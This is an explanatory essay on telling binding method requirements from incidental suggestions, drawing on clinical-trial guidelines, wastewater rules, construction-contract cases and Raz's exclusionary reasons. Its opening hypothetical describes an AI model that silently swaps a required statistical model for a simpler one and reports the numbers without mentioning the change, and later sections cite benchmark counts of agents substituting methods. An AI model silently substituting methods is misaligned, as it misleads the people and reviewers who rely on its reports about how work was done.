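# When a requested method is itself a binding requirement

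## What it means for a method to be required

A binding method requirement is a named method that the worker must use even if another would give an acceptable result, unless someone with authority agrees to a change. An incidental suggestion is a method that the requester named as one way to get the result and would let the worker replace. The same wording can express either. Telling them apart matters in drug laboratories, clinical trials, cryptography and the reproduction of published research, and it matters more as people give such work to AI systems.

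Suppose an analyst has blood-pressure readings from patients who took either a drug or a placebo and were scheduled for eight visits. She asks an AI assistant to fit a mixed model for repeated measures with an unstructured covariance matrix and to report the difference between the groups at the last visit. As *The mixed model for repeated measures for cluster randomized trials* describes it, this model treats each visit as its own category instead of fitting a line or curve through time, and it uses every reading, including those from patients who missed some visits. "Unstructured" means that the model places no constraint on how readings at different visits vary together. With eight visits, the model has 36 variances and covariances to estimate (8 × 9 / 2), and in a small dataset the software's search for the best-fitting values may fail to converge, meaning that it never settles on an answer.

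The assistant then fits a simpler model with a "compound symmetry" structure, which assumes that any two readings from the same patient are equally correlated, so it needs 2 numbers instead of 36. This model runs at once. The assistant reports a difference of −4.1 mmHg with a 95% interval from −7.6 to −0.6. Nothing about these numbers looks wrong, and the assistant does not mention that it changed the model.

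This may do no harm in an exploratory notebook, where the analyst only wants to know whether the drug deserves a closer look. *Efficacy of micro-video psychological training camp for reducing depression and anxiety*, a randomised trial, ran its main analysis with the unstructured model, repeated it with compound symmetry, and got substantively identical results.

A substitute for the required method can give the right estimate on average and still produce too many false positives. *Statistical analysis of longitudinal data on tumour growth in mice experiments* compared several models on 3,000 simulated datasets, with 6 mice per group and 15 measurements per mouse. The fullest model failed to converge in 1% to 50% of the datasets, depending on the scenario, which would give an analyst a reason to switch to a simpler one. In one scenario with correlated measurements, the fullest model and a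 model that treated each mouse's measurements as independent both gave the right answer on average, to four decimal places. But the independence model found an effect where none existed 11.6% of the time, against the intended 5%. Another simple model, which allowed for correlation between neighbouring measurements, stayed at 5.0%. The average estimates would not have shown which of the two simple models had the higher false positive rate.

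Suppose the analyst's request is part of an application to market the drug. A year earlier, the company wrote its analysis plan, which fixes a study's statistical methods before the results are known, and specified the unstructured model. ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a guideline for marketing applications in Europe, Japan and the United States, states that confidence in a trial's conclusions depends partly on how closely the team follows its protocol. It also states that in a confirmatory trial, which tests hypotheses stated in advance, the team should explain and document any unavoidable change and examine its effect. The assistant switches models without doing any of this. A reviewer will assume that −4.1 came from the planned model, and the interval excludes zero so narrowly that modestly understating the uncertainty could decide the outcome.

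*Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, the protocol of a trial on anxiety in elite athletes, specifies one comparison within one mixed model as the only test on which the trial's confirmatory conclusion depends. By contrast, the ICH guideline lets exploratory trials change in response to accumulating results, but these trials cannot serve as the formal proof that a drug works.

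### Result, method and reason

The analyst typed the same sentence in both settings. A request like hers can contain the result she wants (a group difference with an interval that reflects its uncertainty), the method she names, and her reason for naming it. People usually state the first two and leave out the third. She may have copied the model's name from an old script, she may need a figure comparable with last year's study, or the company may have told a regulator it would use that model.

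Whether a substitute is acceptable depends on why she named the model, which she did not say. If she named it only because she thought it would give a good estimate, a substitute that gives an equally good one serves her purpose. If she named it for a reason other than the quality of the estimate, even a better estimate from another model cannot make up for the change of method. It is still not comparable with last year's estimate or the analysis that the company promised.

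Requirements come in two basic forms. A prescriptive specification sets out how the worker must do the work, while a performance specification sets out the result the work must achieve and leaves the method open. A customer who tells a laundry to wash a jumper by hand in cold water has given a prescriptive specification. A customer who asks it to get the wine stain out without ruining the fit has given a performance specification, and can check the work by looking at the jumper and trying it on. The customer who asked for a hand wash has to rely on what the laundry tells her, because a jumper that came through a machine wash unharmed looks just like one washed by hand.

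Requiring a method can also make the result less accurate. One task in *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark of building-engineering tasks for AI agents, was to model a heat pump. Of 18 runs that received a workflow from the engineer who contributed the task, 15 followed it step by step and reproduced his score of 94.4. Eleven runs that looked at where the model's errors fell found an operating mode that his method had missed, and scored 99.5 or more. The workflow was a poor requirement if only accuracy matters, but someone who needs the engineer's own model reproduced would have to count the higher-scoring runs as failures.

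A method is not binding just because it is written as an instruction. A recipe is written as instructions, yet a cook who wants a cake and has no butter can use oil. Moore (2023) reports in *Requiem for a Concept* that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz classed instructions for baking a cake as "technical rules" rather than mandatory rules.

### What "binding" adds to "preferred"

A worker can weigh a preference against the effort of meeting it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the analyst would accept two extra hours of work to have the unstructured model. If getting it to run would take six hours, a sensible worker uses the simpler model and tells her so. If it would take one, he uses the unstructured model. When the method is binding, comparing the hours does not settle which model to use in either case.

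Requiring a method is different from preferring it very strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) gives two cases that support this distinction. High courts have important reasons not to reverse themselves too often, but no legal obligation to refrain. A walker has an obligation to keep off a stranger's lawn, though the reason behind it may be trivial. Some method requirements are like the walker's obligation. A rule about when to round a figure may matter very little on a given day and still be binding.

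Raz's alternative, developed in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), starts from the ordinary reasons for and against an action, such as its cost, its benefits or the pleasure of doing it. He called these first-order reasons. An exclusionary reason is a reason about other reasons, which Moore defines as "a reason not to act for certain reasons." On this account, a valid order adds a first-order reason to do what it requires and excludes some of the worker's own reasons as grounds for doing otherwise. Raz gives the example of a soldier, Jeremy, whose commanding officer orders him to appropriate a tradesman's van. A friend urges him to disobey and offers strong reasons. Jeremy grants that the friend may be right but considers this irrelevant, since the order means that "it is not for you to decide what is best."

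A binding method requirement works the same way. It gives the worker a reason to fit the unstructured model, and it bars him from acting on some of his reasons for fitting another, including his belief that the other is better. A preference works like a mere request, which, on Raz's view as Moore reports it, also creates a new reason but leaves the hearer free to weigh the pros and cons.

The exclusion has limits. Heuer's *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (2023) gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Being a bit tired or tempted by a neighbour's brunch is no ground for breaking the promise, but an elderly relative's urgent need for help may defeat it. By analogy, the exclusion covers a worker's dislike of a slow model, but not his discovery that somebody has swapped the labels on the two treatment groups, which gives him good reason to stop.

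Heuer also stresses that the promise does not cancel the excluded reasons. The brunch would still have been pleasant. Likewise, the worker's technical objections to a required method still count as objections. If he thinks compound symmetry suits the data better, he can make that case to whoever can change the plan, but he may not simply act on it.

If the required method will not run at all, the worker cannot comply, but that does not entitle him to choose another. "The simpler model is good enough" was an excluded reason before the software failed and remains one. On Raz's account, he can keep trying within the method or stop and ask. The assistant in the example treated a failure to converge as permission to switch methods.

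Philosophers dispute whether exclusionary reasons exist. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that ordinary weighing can do everything they are supposed to do. Jeremy could treat the order as a heavy first-order reason that gives way only in exceptional cases, such as preventing gross injustice, and reach the same decision. Others accept a weaker version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models on which an obligation creates only a presumption that the worker should set competing reasons aside, which he can sometimes rebut.

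The choice between these views usually makes little difference to method requirements, because none of them lets a worker replace a binding method just because another is quicker or slightly better. They disagree about cases where the worker is very confident that the required method is seriously wrong, and even then he can usually raise the problem before acting on it. There is also a practical argument for Raz's view. A worker who does not know why the requester named the method cannot weigh that reason properly. His position is much like that of Ann, another of Raz's characters, who is too tired to assess a complicated investment before the offer lapses at midnight and turns it down because she does not trust her judgement. Himma would reply that Ann is simply weighing her reasons for and against making a decision while tired. He may be right, but on either account she does not act on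 an assessment that she is in no position to make.

### Substitution, silence and release

Method substitution means doing the task by a method other than the one named. It becomes silent substitution when the worker does not report it to the people who rely on the work. *Negative affect influences the computations underlying food choice in bulimia nervosa* gives an example of open substitution. The researchers' first model failed to converge because two observations per session were too few to separate two sources of variation. They reported the failure and its cause, described the two alternatives they fitted next, and explained which they kept and why, so a reader who disagrees has the information needed to object.

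A worker who hides that he substituted another method does further damage by escaping accountability, even if his numbers turn out to be right. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* agrees with Raz that authoritative directives pre-empt other reasons, but argues that they do so because whoever holds genuine authority can hold others answerable for complying.

The release authority is the person or body entitled to permit a departure from the required method, and it may not be the person making the request. Craig (2009), in *Raz and His Critics*, sets out an older distinction between being "an authority" on a subject, as an expert is, and being "in authority", as the holder of an office is. The best statistician on a project may be an authority without being in authority. Under the ICH guideline, the responsible personnel, including the trial statistician, approve amendments to trial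 protocols. An analyst who tells the assistant to "just use whatever works" may therefore be permitting a departure that she is not entitled to permit, and the same problem arises under contracts.

No new permission is needed to use a pre-authorised fallback, which is an alternative that the requirement itself allows under stated conditions. If the plan had named compound symmetry as the model to use when the required model failed to converge, the assistant could have fitted it and reported the failure. Any departure from a required method is a deviation, whether someone approved it in advance or discovered it afterwards.

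Two more terms describe what a substitute can change. An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) distinguishes it from the method of estimation and the resulting number. Two methods can produce similar numbers while estimating different things. A guarantee is a property that a method assures in advance, such as an error rate, an optimal answer or a level of security. In the mouse simulation, the independence model aimed at the same quantity as the fullest model, but without the guarantee of a 5% false-alarm rate. A validated method is one that documented tests have shown to be fit for a stated use under stated conditions, and its assurance holds only under those conditions.

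### Why AI agents face the choice so often

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) defines a data-analysis agent as a system that works through many steps with a persistent data environment. It contrasts agents with older workflow software such as Airflow, which runs a sequence of tasks that a developer has specified.

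That difference explains why an agent repeatedly has to choose methods. To carry out the analyst's one-sentence request, it has to decide how to read the file, how to handle missing visits, and which software package and settings to use. If the model fails, the agent has to choose again. Any of these choices can depart from a requirement, and the analyst sees few of them. In a hypothetical case with 40 such choices, each with an independent 1% chance of an unreported departure, the chance of at least one is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

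Agents can depart from a required method in more than one way. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology tasks, separates "wrong method substitution", where the agent used a materially different method, from "method misconfigured", where it used the right method with materially wrong parameters or filters. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, substituting a different procedure accounted for 10 to 16% of the failed attempts that its researchers could group by cause, depending on the agent. Such counts include only failed attempts. An agent can also silently substitute a method in an attempt that appears to succeed, and a check on the final answer alone would miss it.

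## Finding where the requirement comes from and who can waive it

A worker who wants to change a requested method needs to know who has the right to insist on it, often someone other than the person who sent the request. That right may come from a contract, a regulation, the scientific purpose of the work or the need to match an existing system, and who can waive the requirement depends on the source.

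### Who is owed the method

When a contract requires a method, the worker owes it to the other party, and that party can waive the requirement. *AIA Document A201–2017* (2017), a standard form for building contracts from the American Institute of Architects, includes provisions on accepting work that does not conform to the contract.

Waiving a requirement in one contract does not waive the same requirement in the contract above it. Suppose a homeowner's contract with a builder names a brand of pipe, and the builder's contract with a plumber repeats the clause. The builder can excuse the plumber from using that brand, but he still owes it to the homeowner, so he breaches his own contract if he lets the plumber install another.

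When a regulation names the method, the customer who pays for the work usually cannot waive it. For example, a factory in the United States that discharges wastewater under a federal permit must report what the water contains. The federal rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the reported values to come from a listed test procedure or an alternative that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. Where the EPA has approved tests for a pollutant, the permit itself must name an approved test or an approved alternative, according to the agency's notice *Water supply*. The factory's manager orders and pays for the test, but she cannot waive these requirements by asking the laboratory for a cheaper, unapproved one.

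eCFR's *Approval of alternate test procedures for limited use* lets anyone ask a regional EPA official to approve another test procedure for use in that region. According to EPA guidance, a method is not approved just because the agency has reviewed it. Nationwide use requires a change to the regulation, but a single facility can apply for a letter that covers its own wastewater. That letter does not permit a laboratory to use the test for other customers.

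The rules also authorise a fallback in advance. According to EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Sampling*, if no approved test exists for a pollutant, or the approved test fails because something else in the sample interferes with it, a permit applicant may generally use any suitable method. The applicant must describe the method to the permitting authority so that the authority can judge its suitability.

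A study's scientific purpose can make a method binding even without a contract or regulation. Suppose researchers want to know how many cases of a liver disease a cheap blood test misses. A laboratory that replaced the blood test with a biopsy would diagnose the patients more accurately but ruin the study. The laboratory has a duty to the researchers, and to anyone who will act on their findings, to use the blood test. The researchers can waive the requirement, but doing so changes the question the study answers, and they must explain the change to their readers.

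Compatibility can make even an arbitrary method binding. Suppose a customer's accounting system rounds the tax on each invoice line to the nearest penny, adds the results, and rejects any invoice with a different total. Three lines with £1.004 of tax each come to £3.00 by that method. If a programmer's invoicing script adds first and rounds afterwards, it gets £3.01, which is closer to the exact £3.012, but the customer's system rejects the invoice. The requirement comes from the customer, so the programmer's manager, who asked for the script, cannot waive it, though the customer could by changing the check.

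One job can be subject to several of these requirements at once, and the worker then needs a release from each. If the factory has promised a neighbouring fishery that it will use a particular test, it needs the fishery's agreement to use another one, even if it has a letter from the EPA approving the change.

An AI agent usually takes instructions from one person, so it is especially likely to mistake that person's permission for the permission it needs. If she was passing on someone else's requirement, her consent is only evidence that she would not mind.

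### How a preference becomes an obligation

High stakes do not by themselves make a method binding, though they are a reason to choose it carefully. A woman damp-proofing her own house has a lot to lose, but she may change the treatment halfway through without asking anybody. She loses some of that freedom when other people depend on the work and can hold her to account for how she did it.

One reason is that the people who rely on the work often cannot inspect it. A family who swim downstream of the factory cannot test last March's water. They have only a report that a laboratory ran a particular test and got a particular number, and if the laboratory ran a different test, the report misleads them even if the number is right. This reason is much weaker where the user can easily check the result, such as whether a stain has come out of a jumper.

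The evidence of reliability may also apply to only one method. Under the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Approval of alternate test procedures for limited use*, an applicant who wants to use another wastewater test has to justify the change, describe the procedure in detail and supply data comparing its performance with the reference method's. Years of good results with the approved test are not evidence about the substitute until someone has compared the two, even though the substitute may well be better. Drug laboratories hold their staff to validated methods for the same reason.

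Comparing results can require a common method even when several methods are sound. Suppose test A reads 10% higher than test B on the same water, and the legal limit is 50 units. A factory that gets 48 with test B would get 52.8 with test A. If each factory chose its own test, a regulator could not tell whether a factory reporting 48 had cleaner water than one reporting 52 or had only picked the lower-reading test. Either test could be the common method, but no factory can switch on its own.

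Fixing a method early also stops people from choosing it by its result. Say the water is slightly over the limit, and each of three equally good tests has an independent 16% chance of reading under it. A factory that must name its test in advance passes 16% of the time. A factory that runs all three and reports the lowest reading passes 41% of the time (1 − 0.84³). Permission given after the readings are in does not solve this, because whoever gives it may be influenced by them too. For the same reason, trial teams write their analysis plans before they know the results.

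### Liability follows the party who chose

Choosing a method can also mean being responsible if it fails. The clearest example is American building law, which normally leaves the choice to the contractor. *Means Methods Materials* (2016) defines *means and methods* as the usual shorthand for how a project is to be built. The architect decides what the building will be, and the contractor decides how to put it up, for instance whether to use a crane or scaffolding. Before 2017, section 3.3.1 of the architects' standard form gave the contractor control of means and methods, and sole responsibility for them, unless the contract documents gave other specific instructions. Naming a method in those documents therefore limited the contractor's freedom to choose and shifted some of the responsibility away from the contractor. AIA Contract Documents notes in its summary of an earlier edition that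 the section clarified how far the owner must bear the costs of means and methods that the owner requires.

The 2017 edition complicates this by making the contractor responsible for carrying out the work safely even when the architect has specified how to do it, according to *Owner Contractor Relationship Revisions to A201*, a commentary on the changes. A contractor who thinks the specified method is unsafe must give notice and propose another. The architect then judges the proposal only on whether it fits the design intent, and the contractor uses it unless the architect objects. The law firm McCormick Barstow (2018) reports that many people think this shifts responsibility from the architect to the contractor, and points out that the form leaves a problem when the alternative contradicts the contract documents.

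According to McCormick Barstow, the 2017 form neither allows nor requires the contractor to stop work while the architect decides. A version of the clause on Law Insider forbids him to continue with the affected part of the work without written instructions. Whether a contractor who objects to a method must stop or keep working while he waits for an answer may therefore depend on which version he signed.

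The leading case on who bears the risk of a prescribed design is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin, a contractor, agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. The government's plans required him to move a section of a six-foot brick sewer that crossed the site, and prescribed the dimensions, material and location of the replacement. He built the replacement as prescribed, and the government accepted it.

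About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide. The new section burst in several places and water flooded the excavation. Investigators found a dam in a connecting sewer, which had diverted most of the water into the six-foot sewer. The dam was not on any of the plans Spearin received, and the officials in charge did not know about it either. They did know the sewers had overflowed before, but nobody had told him.

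Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to go back to work unless the government took responsibility for the damage and for the danger that remained. After 15 months of investigation and correspondence, the Secretary of the Navy annulled the contract.

The U.S. Supreme Court began with the rule that someone who agrees to do a possible thing for a fixed price gets no extra money when it turns out to be difficult. But it held that the government, by prescribing the sewer's character, dimensions and location, had implicitly warranted that a sewer built that way would be adequate. General clauses requiring Spearin to examine the site and check the plans did not cancel this warranty. The court upheld an award of $141,180.86, made up of the $81,180.86 he had spent beyond what the government had paid him and the $60,000 profit he would have made. It added that the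 risk might have been his if the contract had not included relocating the sewer.

A New York appellate court, citing the U.S. Supreme Court, ruled in 1992 that a contractor must build exactly what a design specification prescribes and is not responsible if the design fails to do its job. Barnes & Thornburg's *Construction Law Update* (2018) explains that a contractor who wants to use this defence must show that he strictly followed the specifications. A builder who quietly replaces a prescribed sewer pipe with one he considers stronger may therefore lose this defence if the sewer later bursts, even if his pipe really was stronger.

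The court in *N.J. Magnam Co. v. Fuller* put the risk of unworkable plans on the builder. It found no implied warranty that plans are workable, and held that a builder should check them before signing or insist on a clause covering the point. That is now a minority position, since nearly every American state has at least one case endorsing the *Spearin* rule, according to ASCE's *A New Twist* (2021). A contractor can still take on the risk by guaranteeing a result. An old treatise in Chest of Books' *Performance Not Dependent On Benefit To Adversary Party* states that such a contractor is liable even for defects in the specifications he was given, though courts avoid reading a guarantee that way when they can.

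An owner can also take on the risk after the contract is signed. ConstructionRisk, commenting on a case in which the contractor had followed the owner's instructions, says that directives given during the work count as much as specifications in the contract. By analogy, a client who tells a consultant halfway through a project to use a forecasting model the client prefers should expect to be responsible for some of its errors.

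### Is an equivalent result enough?

*Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, which New York's highest court decided in 1921, is the obvious case to cite for the view that a worker has done his job if the result is just as good. Open Casebook's *Breach and Damages* reprints the opinions. Jacob & Youngs built George Kent a country house for a little over $77,000. The specifications required the wrought-iron pipe to be galvanised, lap-welded "standard pipe" of Reading manufacture. Kent moved in around June 1914, and the following March he learned that some of the pipe came from other factories.

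Kent's architect ordered the builder to replace the pipe. By then most of the plumbing was inside the walls, so replacing it would have meant demolishing substantial parts of the finished house. The builder refused, was denied the certificate it needed for the final payment, and sued for the remaining $3,483.46. At trial, the builder tried to prove that the other brands matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost. The judge excluded this evidence and directed a verdict for Kent. An appeal court ordered a new trial, and Kent appealed.

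Kent lost by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, accepted that the builder had broken its promise. The court had to decide whether using Reading pipe was a condition of payment, in which case the builder forfeited the balance, or an independent promise, in which case the builder could collect the balance but owed Kent damages. Cardozo held that courts should weigh the purpose of the term, the desire it was meant to satisfy, the excuse for departing from it and the cruelty of enforcing it. He concluded that forfeiture would be out of all proportion to the fault. The evidence supported a finding that a subcontractor's inattention had caused the mistake. The brands differed only in the name stamped on the pipe every six or seven feet, and even Kent's architect had missed it when he inspected the delivery.

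The damages were small for a similar reason. An owner can normally recover the cost of fixing the work. When that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, he recovers only the difference in value between what he got and what he ordered, which here would be "either nominal or nothing." Cardozo gave the example of a foundation specified in Vermont granite but built partly, through a subcontractor's blunder, with New Hampshire granite of the same quality, and said the builder would not have to pay the cost of reconstruction.

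Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, gave a different account. The house needed between 2,000 and 2,500 feet of pipe. When the first 1,000 feet or so arrived, the builder's superintendent reminded the plumbing foreman that it all had to be Reading pipe, and they checked that it was. After that, the foreman ordered pipe by length without naming a manufacturer, and nobody checked what arrived. When the subcontractor later uncovered about 900 feet of pipe, only 70 feet was Reading. McLaughlin thought the substitution was either intentional or the result of neglect so gross that it amounted to the same thing. He also thought Kent was entitled to Reading pipe whatever his reason for wanting it, even if it was "a mere whim". He quoted an earlier case in which the court said that a builder may not replace the plain Doric column in the contract with a costlier Corinthian one.

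Although the builder won, the majority opinion gives little support to the view that an equivalent result is enough. Cardozo denied that builders have a general licence to install whatever they consider "just as good". He accepted that substitution might matter more in art than in things of mere utility. His leniency covered only innocent and trivial mistakes: "The willful transgressor must accept the penalty of his transgression." Kent asked for a rehearing, citing another clause that required the builder to replace defective work. The New York Court of Appeals refused in *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), explaining that the law had limited the remedy to damages without nullifying the promise. Reading pipe therefore remained a binding method requirement throughout, in the sense that the builder owed it and breached the contract by not installing it.

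Cardozo wrote that the parties were also free "by apt and certain words" to make performance of every term a condition of payment. If the contract had stated that the builder would receive no final payment unless every length of pipe came from Reading, he would probably have lost even though the pipe he used was equivalent. The court was deciding what to presume when a contract does not state the consequence of a breach.

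The analyst's assistant in the blood-pressure example would fare worse than Jacob & Youngs under this reasoning, because it changed the model deliberately and didn't say so. Enforcing the requirement would also be much less cruel. Cardozo was reluctant to impose forfeiture partly because nobody can hand back plumbing that has become part of a house. A newly finished analysis is not yet part of anything else, and the assistant could have reported the failure and asked before anyone relied on the number.

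### When the method should stay free

There is a good general case against prescribing methods at all. A fixed method reflects only what people knew when they chose it. *Guidelines Establishing Sampling* acknowledges this for wastewater, where laboratories keep developing new techniques even for pollutants that already have an approved test. In the heat-pump task, following the engineer's workflow made agents somewhat less accurate. Prescribed methods can also be needlessly expensive, because the person doing the work often knows a cheaper way that the person who ordered it doesn't.

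Some requirements stay in force after the reason for them is gone. A company might insist that staff split every report into files of under 2 MB because its mail server once rejected anything larger, and keep the rule for years after replacing the server. Requesters also have a selfish reason to leave the method open. Under *Spearin*, an owner who prescribes the sewer takes on the risk that it is inadequate, but more of that risk stays with the contractor if she asks for a dry site and leaves the design to him.

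The arguments for letting workers choose their own method hold when the people who rely on the result can check it themselves, don't need to compare it with results from another method, and can hold the worker responsible if it fails. Much ordinary work meets these conditions. For example, a manager who can look through a list of duplicate customer records gains little by dictating the algorithm that finds them. Freedom also makes sense early in a project, when the team is still finding out which method works and nobody outside it relies on the answer yet.

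Where other people do rely on the named method, the same arguments are reasons to change the requirement, and the worker should put them to whoever can change it. He is badly placed to act on them alone, because a rule that has lost its purpose looks to him much like a rule whose purpose nobody has told him. The wastewater regulation deals with this reasonably well by keeping the listed test binding while letting anyone who thinks another is better apply to use it and show the data. Applying takes time, and some good methods will go unused while their supporters collect the evidence. Without this process, though, the family downstream would have to trust each laboratory's opinion of its own methods.

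## Telling a binding method from an incidental suggestion

A worker has to know that a requirement exists before he looks for someone who can waive it. Requesters rarely state whether the method they name is binding, so he has to judge from other evidence. The cues below start with the wording of the request, which he can check in seconds, then cover the surrounding documents and files, which take longer to read but are usually better evidence.

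### Cues in the wording

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) gives obligation words fixed meanings for use in technical documents that describe how computers on the internet communicate. "MUST", "SHALL" and "REQUIRED" mark an absolute requirement. "SHOULD" means that there may be valid reasons to do something else, but the reader has to understand and weigh the consequences first. "MAY" marks something optional.

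A specification might contain the lines "The server MUST send times in UTC" and "The server SHOULD compress long replies." A programmer whose server is short of processing power can leave out the compression after considering users with slow connections. He can't send local times, because the program at the other end will read them as UTC and get the hour wrong. Bradner also told authors to use these words sparingly, and not to impose a method that systems don't need in order to work together. A MUST in a well-written specification is therefore some evidence that another system relies on the method.

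Capitals can also show whether a "must" is binding. OASIS, which publishes software standards, discusses an example in which the lower-case "must" only states an aim, while the upper-case "MUST"s are conditions of conforming to the standard.

The ISO/IEC Directives, which set the drafting rules for many international standards, use "shall" for a requirement ("the laboratory shall record the temperature"), "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. They use "must" only for obligations that come from outside the standard, such as a law ("the laboratory must hold a licence"), which a standards committee cannot waive.

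Everyday requests follow neither convention. "You must try the new charting tool" is a recommendation, while "Could you use the archived script for the journal's figures?" may be a politely phrased requirement.

An exact version, parameter or standard number is a fairly good cue that a method is binding. "Run this with version 4.1.3 of the package and random seed 2071" is more likely to bind than "Run this in R", because few people know which version they are using unless something depends on it. Buyers are similarly specific when they want a particular text to bind. One rule in Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 11 crosswalk*, a law firm's comparison of older and newer versions of the US federal purchasing rules, requires agencies that cite a listed specification to give its approval date and the dates of any amendments, and bars them from simply referring to "the issue in effect on the date of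 the solicitation." But a requester can also paste a version number from an old script without noticing it.

"Supply Reading pipe, no substitutes" makes the brand a requirement, but "Supply Reading pipe or equal" lets the supplier use another brand as long as it meets the required characteristics. *Use of brand name or equal purchase descriptions*, a federal purchasing rule, requires an agency that uses the "or equal" wording to describe the physical, functional or performance characteristics that an equal product must have.

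He must also disclose the substitution. *Brand Name or Equal* (1999), the standard provision for such purchases, requires a supplier who offers an equal to identify it by make or model, include literature describing it, and explain any planned modifications. If his offer doesn't clearly indicate that the product is an equal, he must deliver the named brand. A supplier who ships an equal without saying so in his offer has therefore not delivered what he owes, even though the buyer was willing to consider substitutes.

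Sometimes a general clause adds "or equal" to every trade name in a contract. *Material and Workmanship* (1984), a clause for federal construction contracts, treats a trade name as a standard of quality. Unless the contract provides otherwise, it lets the contractor use any material or process that the contracting officer judges equal. Under that clause, Jacob & Youngs could have put another brand of pipe in a government building without breaching its contract, if the officer judged it equal. A worker therefore has to read the general clauses as well as the line that names the method.

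Federal rules let an agency require one manufacturer's product only if that product is essential and market research shows that other companies' products won't do, according to Crowell & Moring's comparison. The US Department of Defense requires a written justification even for "brand name or equal" descriptions. When a federal buyer rules out equals, a bidder can reasonably assume that someone had to justify the choice.

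A stated reason is often the best cue, because the worker can check whether it would still apply if they used a different method. Suppose a manager writes, "Convert the invoices at the 31 March exchange rate, because the loan agreement uses it." A newer rate would give a more accurate value today but the wrong figure under the agreement. If she writes, "Convert them at the 31 March rate, because that's the one I have open," the reason no longer applies once the worker finds a newer rate.

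### Cues outside the wording

A reference to a plan, protocol or contract is strong evidence that the method is binding, because those documents usually record a promise to someone. "Analyse the survey as in section 4 of the plan" is likely to be a requirement, while "Analyse it the way Priya did her pilot" is more likely to be a convenient example. The worker should read the plan before deciding. Section 4 may name a method and a pre-authorised fallback, or it may require only "a suitable regression model", in which case he has more freedom than the request suggested.

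When a request names an outside reader, such as a regulator, an auditor or a journal, the method is more likely to be binding and replacing it can do more damage. "Add up the van's mileage from the fuel receipts. It's for the tax inspector" calls for more care than the same request followed by "I'm wondering whether to buy a second van." The odometer may be more accurate in both cases, but the firm may have told the inspector how it calculates mileage, so the worker needs to check whether it has before using the odometer.

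The need to match existing results is a sign that the method is binding, but it is easy to miss because the requester may signal it with a single word such as "update", "again" or "add". Someone who says "Add September to this unemployment chart" needs a figure counted in the same way as those for the earlier months. If the requester asks only "Roughly how many people were out of work in September?", the worker can use the best source he can find.

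A project's files may help show whether a method is required when the request doesn't. Suppose a biologist asks an AI agent to "fit a growth curve to these plate readings." If the readings are in a folder with a signed protocol, a validation report and a test that compares new output with saved values, the agent should look for a required method. It should also check that the protocol covers this experiment, since people often start a project by copying an old folder. If the readings are instead in a folder called `scratch`, beside four abandoned scripts that each use a different curve, the agent can choose a curve itself.

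Several cues that agree are weaker evidence than they seem if they come from the same source. A company's template may put "shall", a version number and a standard's title into every work order, even when nobody cares which method is used.

### Misleading cues and silent requirements

A supervisor in a drug laboratory might write, "Can you quickly check the strength of batch 12? Doesn't matter how." She is probably in a hurry, but if the laboratory will use the result to decide whether the batch can go on sale, the validated method is still required. Colleagues who work under strict rules every day have little reason to repeat them to each other, so a relaxed tone among them is weak evidence that the method is optional.

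Emphasis can also make a preference look like a binding requirement. "It MUST be a PowerPoint, I can't stand anything else," about a poster for the office picnic, shows how strongly the requester feels, but not that anyone else is relying on PowerPoint. People can make a matter of taste binding, as Judge McLaughlin thought Kent had done with his pipe, but capital letters alone are poor evidence that they have. The worker should use PowerPoint if he has it. If he doesn't, he can make the poster in another program and tell the requester, because at worst she will complain and he will have to make it again.

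Some requirements go unstated because the field takes them for granted. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant, without saying how, to correct an entry in last year's ledger that reads £540 instead of £450. Typing over the number would give the right balance, but bookkeepers normally correct closed accounts with a new entry, here one that subtracts £90, so that an auditor can see both the mistake and the correction.

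An outsider has a better chance of finding such a rule by looking at how people in the field have done the same job before, since the request itself won't reveal it. If every past correction in the ledger is a separate entry, there is probably a reason. He can also tell the bookkeeper exactly what he plans to do. "I'll overwrite the £540" would make the bookkeeper object, but if he asks "Does it matter how I fix this?", the bookkeeper might say no, never imagining that he would overwrite the figure.

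### When a question is worth its cost

If the cues don't settle whether the method is binding, the worker has to decide whether to ask. Let *p* be the chance that it is binding, *L* the loss from wrongly replacing it, and *c* the loss from asking, including the requester's time and any delay. Silent substitution has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while asking has a loss of *c* if it gets a reliable answer. So asking is better when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

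Suppose *p* = 0.05 and *c* = $50. If the blood-pressure analysis is part of an application to market the drug, a wrong substitution might cost the company $40,000 in repeated work and delay. The expected loss is then $2,000 (0.05 × $40,000), which is more than *c*, so the assistant should ask. If the analysis is for a private notebook, and a wrong substitution would waste only $100 worth of the analyst's time, the expected loss is $5, and the assistant should not interrupt her.

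*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version of this rule for AI agents. The agent estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or none if no net value is positive.

*L* matters as much as *p*, so a rule such as "ask whenever the chance is above 20%" would give the wrong answer in the drug application. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that a fixed threshold on the probability of a need is not guaranteed to be optimal. It also shows that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change what the agent believes, what it may do, or how good its options are. A worker who intends to use the named method regardless of the answer therefore has no reason to ask whether it is binding.

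Following the named method is often the cheapest choice. With the same *p* and *c*, the worker does better to follow it without asking if it costs him less than about $53 more than the substitute. At a $53 difference, asking costs about the same as following the method, because he pays $50 to ask and still has a 5% chance of having to spend the $53. An AI agent that can run a slow method overnight for a few dollars should usually run it without asking.

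These sums are only for a worker who doesn't know whether the method binds.

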